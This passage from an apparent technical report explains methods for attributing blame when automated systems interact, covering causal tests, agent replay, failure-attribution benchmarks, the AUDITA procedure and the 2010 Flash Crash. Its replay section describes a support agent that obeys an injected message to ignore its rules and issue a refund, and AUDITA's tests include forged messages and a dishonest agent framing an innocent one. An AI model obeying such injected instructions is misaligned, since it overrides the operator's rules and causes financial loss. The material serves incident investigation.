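A list of causes leaves out how close each one came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures this with a *degree of responsibility*, a number from 0 to 1. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on an event, that event's degree is 1/(*k* + 1). An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the paper's example of an election with 11 voters, if the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

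At 40 MW the trip already depends on each controller, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. At 60 MW the trip depends on A only after the investigator switches off one other controller, so *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same is true of B and C.

These degrees add up to 3 in the 40 MW case and 1.5 in the 60 MW case, so they are not shares of the loss. A court that made each company pay a fraction of the loss equal to its degree would collect 150% of the loss in the 60 MW case.

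The *Shapley value* does produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, but it can also divide losses. The investigator imagines switching on the controllers one at a time, notes which one trips the line, and repeats this for every possible order. Each controller's share is the fraction of orders in which it trips the line. At 60 MW, the second controller switched on always trips the line. Each controller is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. At 40 MW, the last controller always trips the line, and each again gets 1/3. The shares add up to 1, but they don't show that any one company could have prevented the trip at 40 MW but not at 60 MW.

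The example can be extended with an automatic limiter that should have cut the load before the switch tripped the line, but did not. A failure to act is an *omission*, and both methods can represent it with a variable, like any other event. At 60 MW, a working limiter would have prevented the trip whatever the controllers did, so its failure has a degree of 1. The controllers' degrees stay at 1/2.

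For the Shapley value, there are now four events and 24 possible orders. The limiter's failure completes the conditions for a trip if at least two controllers come before it, which happens in half the orders. A controller completes them only if it comes third, after the limiter's failure and one other controller, which happens in four of the 24 orders, or 1/6.

| Situation | Degree, each controller | Degree, limiter | Shapley value, each controller | Shapley value, limiter |
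|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW each, no limiter | 1 | – | 1/3 | – |
| 60 MW each, no limiter | 1/2 | – | 1/3 | – |
| 60 MW each, limiter fails | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The limiter's failure halves every controller's Shapley value, although the controllers did the same thing as before. A company facing a bill based on these values would have good reason to look for more safeguards that failed. The degrees are more useful for deciding what to repair. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check how well a system tolerates faults, since any component with a degree of 1 could have changed the outcome on its own. Fixing the limiter alone would have prevented this trip, but persuading one company to stop charging would not have.

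The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both shrink when there are many small contributors. If 100 controllers each drew 2 MW, 49 others would have to switch off before any one became decisive. Each controller would have a degree of responsibility of 1/50 and a Shapley value of 1/100. Neither method identifies a culprit in such cases, which Reid and colleagues describe as diffuse causation.

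An investigator has to limit which omissions to consider, because countless actions that nobody took would have prevented the trip. The encyclopedia gives the example of the Spanish Armada, whose defeat also depended on Martian spaceships not coming to its aid. Here, a battery company with no connection to the line could have installed a battery beside it but didn't. The investigator should therefore decide beforehand which actions somebody had a duty to take, or had led others to expect, and include only failures to take those actions. *AUDITA* applies such a limit by giving an omission a variable only if somebody had a duty to avoid it.

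Courts also treat overdetermined omissions differently from overdetermined actions. Suppose the limiter needed a sensor from one supplier and a breaker from another, and neither part worked. Repairing only one wouldn't have made the limiter work, so neither fault passes the but-for test, just as neither controller did at 60 MW. Both faults pass the NESS test, but according to the encyclopedia, courts mostly find nobody liable for omissions of this kind, even when each party had a duty to act.

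Neither degrees of responsibility nor shares account for what the parties knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that one of their rifles holds a live round but not which. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

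This is useful for systems that can't see one another. Suppose that before charging at 60 MW, company A thought there was a 50% chance that both other sites were idle, a 30% chance that one was charging at 60 MW, and a 20% chance that both were. Its degree of responsibility would be 0 if both were idle, because the line wouldn't trip, 1 if one was charging, and 1/2 if both were. A's degree of blame is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.4. If A had known that both were charging, its degree of blame would have been 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer may argue about what a party should have known, which for A could include what a phone call to the other sites would have revealed.

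### When one cause gets there before another

In a variant with different timing, A and B are each drawing 60 MW when the line trips, and C's controller connects two seconds later, when the line is already dead. The order of events isn't in doubt, because two seconds is far longer than the clock errors of about a tenth of a second in the earlier battery example.

Nobody would call C a cause, since it acted after the harm, but it affects the but-for test for A and B. Without A, the line would have stayed up with B's 60 MW until C connected two seconds later. The load would then have reached 120 MW, and the line would have tripped anyway. A therefore fails the test, and B fails it for the same reason. This is *preemption*, in which one event would have caused the harm but another caused it first.

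The NESS test handles this case easily. A's and B's loads formed a set sufficient to trip a live line. No set containing C's load was sufficient, because the line was already dead when C connected.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also works, but only with a more detailed model. If the only variables are the three loads and whether the line tripped, the model is the same as in the earlier 60 MW case and does not distinguish C from A and B. The investigator has to split the outcome into an early trip, which happens if A and B together exceed 100 MW, and a late trip, which happens if the line is still up when C connects and the total then exceeds 100 MW. The line tripped early, so there was no late trip. If the investigator holds the late trip at "did not happen" and removes A, the line does not trip, so A is a cause. B is a cause for the same reason. C is not, because the early trip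 still happens without it.

Another solution is to define the harm as *this trip at this moment* rather than *a trip*. A and B then pass the but-for test, because if either had been absent, the line would have tripped two seconds later. Many courts and writers handle preemption this way. Wright and Puppe object that the law does not usually count the time of an injury as part of the injury, and that a cause does not always make the harm happen sooner. In a well-known puzzle they cite, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. Emptying the canteen causes the traveller to die of thirst, but quite possibly later than the poison would have killed them.

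The choice between the two descriptions should depend on what the inquiry is for. An engineer who wants to prevent outages should ask about *a trip*, because stopping A alone would have delayed the outage by only two seconds. If customers lost power for an hour, two seconds also makes almost no difference to their loss, and a defendant might argue that it shouldn't pay for an outage that was coming anyway. Wright and Puppe treat that argument as a possible limit on liability, separate from causation, so on their view A still caused the outage.

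### Four objections

The most serious objection is that the answer depends on which variables the investigator chooses. In the example where each site draws 60 MW, A and B might belong to the same company, and the investigator might use one variable for that company's combined 120 MW. The line would have stayed up without that 120 MW, so the company is a cause with a degree of 1. The line would still have tripped without C, and under the modified definition C is no longer even part of a cause, although nothing about the line or the lorries has changed.

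The result also depends on the range of values each system's action could have taken. If A's lorries could feed 20 MW back into the line, A could have brought the total down to exactly 100 MW, and it would pass the but-for test. In Halpern's example, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the older versions of the definition, whether the smaller polluter is a cause depends on how much the larger one *could* have dumped.

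Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame a road accident on the design of the road, while a sociologist blames the pub where the driver got drunk, and both answers can be reasonable. But they argue that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations. For example, anyone can check whether 120 MW trips the line. The modeller must also be able to defend the choice of variables, as a lawyer would in court.

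An investigator can run the analysis with several defensible models and report which conclusions hold under all of them. In the example, the company behind A and B is involved in the trip under both models, and only C's status changes. That difference matters particularly if C's operator proposed one of the models.

A related objection is that people tend to pick out the unusual event as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as always, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. Leaving at 5:20 would have prevented the delay, but most people would still say the traffic caused it. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are, and compare the real situation only with those that are at least as normal.

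However, "normal" can mean what usually happens or what the rules require. Suppose each site drew 40 MW, and compare what they usually draw with what their contracts allow:

| Site | Usual load | Contract limit | Load that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 MW | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| B | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| C | 20 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |

C did something unusual by the standard of habit, but by the standard of the contracts the departure was A's, because it drew twice what it was allowed. If everyone had followed either standard, the total draw would have been exactly 100 MW and the line would have stayed up. Each company will prefer the standard under which it was behaving normally.

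The investigator can sensibly begin by establishing, without any standard of normality, that all three loads made a difference, and then apply a standard and state which one it is. The choice of standard has large effects. In *AUDITA*'s tests, changing the standard of duty while keeping the causal facts the same changed the finding of who was culpable in about 70% of cases.

The third objection is that **feedback loops have no natural starting point**. The Halpern-Pearl definition, as Halpern states it, applies only to models without feedback. But suppose each charging controller keeps its power constant by raising its current when the line's voltage falls. The extra current lowers the voltage further, so the other controllers raise theirs.

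The usual solution is to give each moment its own variables. A's current at one second affects the voltage at the next, which affects B's current a second later, so the loop becomes a chain. Halpern notes that these variables change nothing essential in the analysis of preemption. But they do not settle where the chain begins, because every rise in current results from an earlier fall in voltage, and the earliest recorded change may be first only because the logs start there.

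It often makes more sense to treat each controller's *rule* as the variable. Each company chose its controller's rule before the incident, so the rule is not part of the loop. The investigator can then ask whether the voltage would have collapsed if A's controller had followed a different rule, such as holding its current steady. The same approach suits the Amazon booksellers, where the multipliers explain far more than any single day's price. The investigator still has to choose an alternative rule and justify that choice, just as with the choice of variables.

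Finally, **exact computation becomes infeasible** as the number of events grows. To decide whether one event is a cause under the modified definition, an investigator may have to try holding each combination of the other variables fixed. With 20 other variables there are about a million combinations, and with 40 about 1.1 trillion. Halpern proves the problem is *NP-complete*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

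Checking a proposed cause is much easier than finding one. If someone proposes a cause and names the variables to hold fixed, one recalculation shows whether the harm disappears. Some incidents also have a structure that makes the search simple. In the example with 100 controllers, only the total load on the line mattered, so counting was enough to find the degrees. In other cases the investigator has to narrow the search, for example to events with a recorded connection to the harm. This works only if the record includes the connection that mattered.

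### Looking for missing control

Safety engineers often avoid asking which party was the cause. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, developed *Why-Because Analysis* in the 1990s for accidents in complex systems. The analyst starts from the accident, repeatedly asks why each event happened, and draws the answers as a graph. Each arrow from a factor to an event must pass a but-for test, meaning that the event would not have happened without that factor. The analyst also checks that the factors leading to an event were together enough to produce it. If they weren't, the graph is missing a factor.

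For the charging sites, the graph would show that the line tripped because the load exceeded 100 MW and the limiter didn't act. The check for sufficiency is valuable here because it can reveal an omission that no log recorded. Tracing the causes one step further back is harder when each site draws 60 MW, because no single site's load passes the but-for test. The analyst can draw one box labelled "at least two sites were drawing 60 MW", which passes the test but doesn't distinguish between the companies.

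Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, moved further away from chains of events. Her accident model *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) dates from 2004. It treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits that keep a system safe, which is possible even when every component works as designed. *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for applying the model to an accident that has happened. An analyst works through roughly these steps:

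1. Identify the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it. Here, the load must stay at or below 100 MW.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what was supposed to enforce the limit, what instructions they could give and what information came back to them. It includes people and organisations as well as machines.
3. For each part of the structure, work out what it did or failed to do, and why that made sense given the information it had.
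4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication between its parts or changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend changes.

At the third step, each controller had accurate information about its own lorries and none about the line. At the fourth, the analyst might find that nobody had divided the line's capacity among the three companies, and that each company had assumed the limiter would deal with any overload. Perhaps nobody had tested the limiter since the third site opened.

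These findings are the same whether each site drew 40 MW or 60, and whether or not C connected two seconds late. Overdetermination and preemption make it hard to say whose load made the difference, but in every version nobody was controlling the total load. CAST is therefore well suited to interaction harms, in which each system may have done what its operator wanted. It also leads directly to repairs, such as sending the line's total load to every controller.

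CAST does not determine anyone's degree of responsibility or share of the loss. This is deliberate, because Leveson regards the search for someone to blame as an obstacle to learning from accidents, but a court or an insurer will still need one of the causal tests. CAST also requires more evidence than logs provide. To understand why a controller's behaviour made sense, an analyst needs design documents and interviews with the people who built and ran it, and a company's competitors can seldom get either. Finally, someone must have the power to carry out CAST's recommendations. The company that owns the line could insist on a shared limit before it connects a site, but in an open environment nobody may have that authority.

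## Testing the explanation by replay, simulation and comparison

The causal tests all depend on what would have happened if some system had acted differently. For the three charging sites, simple addition gives the answer. Nobody has an equation like that for two companies' language models negotiating with each other. An investigator can sometimes use *replay* instead, running the recorded incident again with one action changed to see whether the harm still occurs. When replay is impossible, the investigator can simulate the systems or compare many similar cases.

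### Running the incident again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The payment is the most visible step, but it only carried out the decision before it. An investigator could test that decision as follows:

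1. Restore the agent, its tools and its data to their state just before the decision.
2. Run everything from there without changes, to check that the refund happens again.
3. Restore the same state, replace the decision with a refusal, and let the agent continue.
4. See whether the refund still happens.

An investigator can replay the events with one of the agent's decisions changed and see whether the harm still occurs. If it doesn't, the decision made a difference. The investigator can also change what the agent read, for example by deleting the rogue instruction, or put a different model in the agent's place.

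The second step matters because a restored copy may not behave like the original even when the two look identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an agent task in which the tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that it could not add variation. The saved copies of each state had identical hashes, but after restoration they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had restarted the sequence of random numbers from the beginning, while the original run was already partway through it.

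Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed this, because they always matched. Saving the position in the random sequence fixed the problem. The script retried failed tools, so the differences never changed the final result, but a language model might respond to a failed tool by trying something else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at existing replay methods for agents and found no report of how often a restored state reproduces the original run.

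The replay also has to undo the action's effects on the outside world. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels an order. If the investigator deletes the cancellation from the agent's conversation but leaves the order cancelled in the database, the replay tests a situation that correct behaviour would not have produced. The investigator has to start the replay before the cancellation, or change both the conversation and the database. The replay should also use simulated tools, because real ones might pay the customer in the refund case a second time.

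### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the original run down to the last bit. This requires the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training), the same software, and the same *seeds* (the numbers that start each random sequence). *AUDITA* met these conditions by using open models with fixed weights and processing one request at a time. A server that handles several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the total because computers round the result of each addition. That small difference can make the model choose a different word, after which the two runs may diverge.

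A company that rents out a model serves many customers at once, and they can't control how it groups their requests. Shah notes that the output of hosted models varies even at a *temperature* of 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and that some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all. By contrast, a model running on the investigator's own machine with a fixed seed and one stream of requests replayed exactly.

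With a hosted model, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. Suppose the unchanged replay ends in a refund in 45 of 50 runs, and the replay without the rogue instruction does in 10 of 50. The instruction raised the refund rate by 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56 to 84. With only five runs of each, a difference of four refunds to two could easily be chance. Even the larger test doesn't prove that the instruction caused the actual refund, because some runs ended in a refund without it.

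Randomness also makes it hard to find the step that caused the harm. When a replay redraws an early decision, it redraws every later one too, so an irrelevant first step can seem to matter only because the agent also redoes the step that did. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes the outcome, because the harm was settled after that.

This rule picks out one step, so for harms that required several failures, Shah adds the Shapley value, which divides responsibility among the steps. In an invented test where two steps both had to fail, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The scores added up to very nearly the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on invented models like this one, where the right answer was known.

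*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to write several corrected versions of a step, then reruns the rest of the task with each. The step counts as responsible if the task succeeds with any version. When the later steps vary from run to run, a step can count as responsible too easily, because each extra attempt is another chance for the task to succeed by luck.

### Naming a culprit from the log alone

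Replay needs working copies of every system, so much research has instead asked a language model to read the log of a failed task and identify the agent and step that caused the failure. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. Of these logs, 58 come from a team that people designed and 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled. For each log, experts agreed on the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best methods in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to *AUDITA*.

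Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents in the logs from the hand-designed team and 3.6 in the others. On the hand-designed team's logs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

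The best 2026 results are much higher. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report the strongest step-level results with their method EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *CoEvo-RSI* with a small model they trained for the job, together with the software around it. Part of their training data came from *AgenTracer*, which labels failures by replaying them and planting errors.

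| Method | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step | Algorithm-built teams: agent | Algorithm-built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading the log | 60.3% | 10.3% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Small model trained for the job | 68.4% | 29.3% | 62.2% | 44.7% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Newer models explain little of the improvement in finding the step. EMFA's results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Su and colleagues had five recent Chinese models read the logs directly, and none found the step in more than 12.1% of the hand-designed team's failures. That comparison did not include any of the strongest closed models.

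EMFA changes how the log is organised. It first works out which steps used the output of which earlier ones. It then traces back from the final failure, marking where each error began, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. It also looks separately for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates. Without the tracing, step accuracy on the hand-designed team's logs fell to 1.7%. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) also follow how content passes between agents. They report better step accuracy than the methods they compared it with, while giving the model up to 97.6% less text to process.

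EMFA chooses among the suspects by asking a model which correction would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues could not run any of the corrections because the Who&When logs are static. The benchmark's own answers are expert opinions for the same reason.

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor, avoids relying on opinion. It replayed successful runs up to some point, inserted a single error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs in which the error turned success into failure. Models do far better on this benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Max, one of the five Chinese models, found the step containing the error in 72.4% of cases. Artificial errors may be easier to spot, which could explain some of the improvement, since *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the answer.

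A more basic difficulty is that many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to check 596 failures by simulated airline and shop assistants. They looked for an action after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the customer's goal, and found one in only 66 cases, or 11.1%. In most cases, the agent had given up while success was still possible.

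In such cases the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end by definition. Always choosing the last step was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step.

Other failures have several reasonable explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 expert-labelled cases that allow for more than one. *AUDITA* reports that in 58.7% of the original Who&When logs, an agent assigned to check or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label identified a different agent as responsible. A method that must name one responsible agent can help to debug a team of agents, but it would be little use for the Amazon price spiral, where neither program made an error.

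### AUDITA

*AUDITA* combines record-keeping, causal analysis and replay in one procedure. It is designed for fleets of robots under the command of AI models, although some of its tests use software agents alone. The procedure has six steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages. Every message also cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it is meant to have.
2. After an incident, the operator defines the harm precisely, such as a robot coming closer to a worker than the safety distance. The software follows the citations backwards to collect the messages that led there.
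3. It drops any message whose effect never reached the outcome. A command to a machine that was already locked off goes no further.
4. It applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages, and to actions that someone had a duty to take but didn't, and calculates degrees of responsibility.
5. It runs the incident again without each proposed cause. A cause stays in the report only if removing it lowers the risk of harm by a margin set in advance.
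6. It compares each agent's conduct with that agent's duties, and reports separately whether the agent breached a duty and whether it was a cause.

A citation is useful evidence because it states that the earlier message was a reason for the sender's own. With an ordinary log, an investigator would have to infer this connection from the timing or content of the messages.

The grade in the fourth step is 1 divided by the total number of events that are either in the cause or held fixed. This gives the charging sites the same degrees as before.

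#### Test results

The first tests used the mathematics agents mentioned earlier, a team of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. The score measures how far the reported degrees of responsibility are from the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. A language model that read the log scored 0.589, the Shapley value 0.223 and AUDITA 0.170. A version of AUDITA without access to the right answers to the problems did slightly better, at 0.159. But when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley value beat AUDITA by 0.041 to 0.111.

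The second set of tests is *CulpaBench*, which the same researchers built from patterns in 42 public reports of robot accidents. It simulates a facility with several robots and includes over 1,000 incidents. The table compares AUDITA with two of the other methods on the main patterns.

| Pattern | *AUDITA* | Language model reading the log | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, either one enough for the harm | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
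| Two identical commands, one with no physical effect | 0 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| One cause gets there before another | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Someone failed to act | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| A command passes through several agents | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

AUDITA's perfect scores show only that the software correctly calculates responsibility under its own definition. They can't show that the definition is right, because the researchers used the same one to calculate the correct answers. They also ran the tests in a simulator, where an incident can always be run again.

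Two other results depend less on that choice. In 300 simulated accidents that no one caused, AUDITA named no culprit. The language models named one every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "none". Another 74 incidents reproduced a common type of fatal accident, in which a robot starts up during maintenance because nobody ordered it to stop. AUDITA blamed only the missing order. When the list of suspects left out the one who had failed to act, the language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs.

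Forged messages had no effect on AUDITA's findings when the record was signed, but without the signatures and seals, the same forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. Deleted messages are harder to deal with because they may have contained anything. In that case AUDITA gives a range of possible degrees, which always included the correct one in the tests.

#### Three assumptions

The first of the three assumptions behind AUDITA's guarantees is that the investigator can replay the systems exactly. With hosted models, AUDITA has to use repeated runs and confidence intervals instead. When the logged runs can't be repeated at all, its advantage disappears. On the Who&When benchmark, a simplified version that uses only the log identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for the benchmark's three standard methods using the same model.

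The second assumption is that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination out of the record, AUDITA missed some of the responsibility but did not overstate anyone's share. In the Amazon case, it would have had no recorded messages to analyze.

The third is that nobody steals a signing key. AUDITA does allow for dishonest agents that use their own keys, and the tests include an attack of this kind. The attacker issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent sends its normal message, and cites that message when issuing the command. This made the innocent agent a cause of the harm in all 600 trials, since the harm would not have happened without its message. AUDITA never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had breached no duty.

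AUDITA can handle about eight possible causes in one second, but each additional one doubles the computing time, so 20 would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks. It also needs the harm to have happened at a particular moment, so it can't deal with damage that builds up gradually. All the tests so far have used simulated incidents or mathematics problems, with no physical robots.

### What the operators would have to share

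These methods require different amounts of cooperation between operators.

| Method | Other operator's log | Working copy of the other operator's system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Needed | Not needed |
| Replay | Needed | Needed for everything that happens after the change |
| *AUDITA* | Needed, with signatures and citations | Needed |
| Simulation | Enough to infer how the system behaves | Not needed |
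| Comparing many cases | Not needed if the outcomes are public | Not needed |

Replay therefore suits what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation runs every agent. AUDITA offers some help when several organisations are involved, because the machine vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can all verify the same record. They would still need to see the messages and run one another's systems to confirm a cause.

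An operator without that access can replay its own half of an incident by feeding its system the messages that the other side sent at the time. This works only until its system acts differently than it did in the incident. If a purchasing agent originally offered $100 and offers $90 in the replay, the supplier's recorded reply is still a response to the $100 offer.

The two companies could avoid this by each running its own agent in a closed test environment and letting the agents exchange messages again. Neither would have to hand over its model, but each would have to restore the right versions and starting states and trust that the other had done the same. A company that expects an unfavorable result has little reason to agree. None of the replay studies above tried this.

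### Simulating a system from the outside

If the other operator won't cooperate, an investigator can model its system from its visible behaviour. For the Amazon booksellers, a spreadsheet with the two multipliers is enough to reproduce the rising prices, and it shows why changing a single action can be the wrong test. If profnath skips one daily reset, both prices stay where they are for a day and then rise just as they would have, one day late.

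Changing a rule, by contrast, can stop the spiral altogether, for example if bordeebook charges no more than 1.0017 times profnath's price.

A simulation is useful only if the model matches the real system. The investigator should check the model against data that was not used to build it, as Eisen's later observations allowed for the multipliers. A program that learns from its sales is much harder to copy from the outside, because its next price may depend on data that only its operator has.

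A regulator that can obtain the real program would do better to test it directly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) suggest that authorities could run pricing algorithms through simulated markets before any harm occurs to see, for example, whether an algorithm punishes a competitor for cutting its price.

### Comparing many cases: German fuel stations

If pricing programs respond to one another in a way that keeps fuel expensive for years, the harm is spread over millions of sales, and an investigator may have no single event to replay and no program to examine. The investigator can still check whether prices are higher where the programs interact than where they don't.

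The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did this for German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data because German stations must disclose their prices. They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' changes
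- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017, when the software companies' publicity suggests that their products became widely available.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because stations may have adopted the software in response to local changes that would have raised their margins (the price of fuel minus its cost) anyway. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted it, reasoning that a head office may encourage or subsidise the software for all its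 stations, regardless of conditions in any one town.

By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and only stations with local competitors saw an increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. According to Clark and Ershov, margins were almost 40% higher in those markets where all stations had adopted than in those where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors gave lower figures but showed the same pattern. Margins rose by 9% on average. In local duopolies, they rose by 28% if both stations adopted but did not change if only one did.

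The comparison between towns with one adopter and towns with two is the best evidence that interaction matters. If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations with no competitors and at stations that were the only adopter in town. It apparently raised margins in neither group, so the extra margin seems to depend on the programs responding to each other.

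The stations' behaviour suggests how this could happen. In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut, but their response to price increases did not change. A station that expects its competitor to match a cut at once has little to gain from cutting.

The conclusion depends on some assumptions. A sudden change in pricing might have another cause, such as a new manager, although that would not explain why so many stations changed at about the same time. The instrument would fail if head offices introduced the software as part of a wider plan to raise margins. The study also does not show whether competing stations used the same program, a question Clark and Ershov want regulators to investigate.

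Even an exactly correct estimate is an average, so it can't explain any one sale. Suppose the two stations in a town would have had an average margin of 8 cents a litre without the software and had 11.2 cents with it, an increase of 40%. A driver who filled up when the margin was 11 cents may have paid 3 cents a litre too much. But margins also vary with the time of day and the cost of crude oil, so the margin might have been 11 cents anyway. To find out, an investigator would need both stations' programs and the data they were using at the time, and would face all the difficulties of replay again.

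## The 2010 Flash Crash as a test of reconstruction

On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, while programs run by hundreds of firms traded with one another. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Two federal agencies investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date for a price agreed now. Both could demand records that private investigators never see, but their staffs still needed almost five months to produce an account, and researchers dispute parts of it.

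### The sequence

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the staffs' joint report of September 2010. The report starts with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trades only on an electronic market run by CME Group, the owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many.

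| Eastern time, p.m. | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling in a market that is already volatile and short of buyers. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell very fast and rarely hold anything for long, are among the first to buy. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, buy it and sell shares and share funds, so the fall spreads to the stock market. |
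| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, passing many of them back and forth. Their combined holdings grow by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and soon begins to recover. |
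| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall. |

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so sharply, and some firms then withdrew from the market. With most ordinary buyers gone, the best remaining orders were sometimes *stub quotes*, placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers post when they don't want to trade. Shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for as little as a cent. Many of the sellers were small investors with stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level.

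The algorithm's 9% rule tied its sales to everyone else's trading. The rule was based on the idea that high volume meant the market could absorb more selling, but contracts that firms pass back and forth add to volume without adding buyers who want to keep them. Under the rule, the 27,000 contracts that high-frequency firms traded in those last seconds would add about 2,400 contracts to the algorithm's sales over the following minute.

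The algorithm's sales would keep growing on their own, as in the loop between the Amazon booksellers, only if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading within the minute, because it sold 9% of the previous minute's volume and 9% of 11 is about one. Nobody recorded how much trading each sale caused, and it can't be worked out from the trading records. Because of the selling rule, total trading was about 11 times the algorithm's sales whenever volume was steady, and more than that whenever volume was rising, whatever caused the rise. An investigator would have to rerun the afternoon with a different selling rule, which would require working copies of many firms' programs.

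### How the staffs rebuilt it

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) only twelve days after the crash. Compliance Week reported that the 151-page report set out six working hypotheses and found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" error, in which someone types the wrong number into an order.

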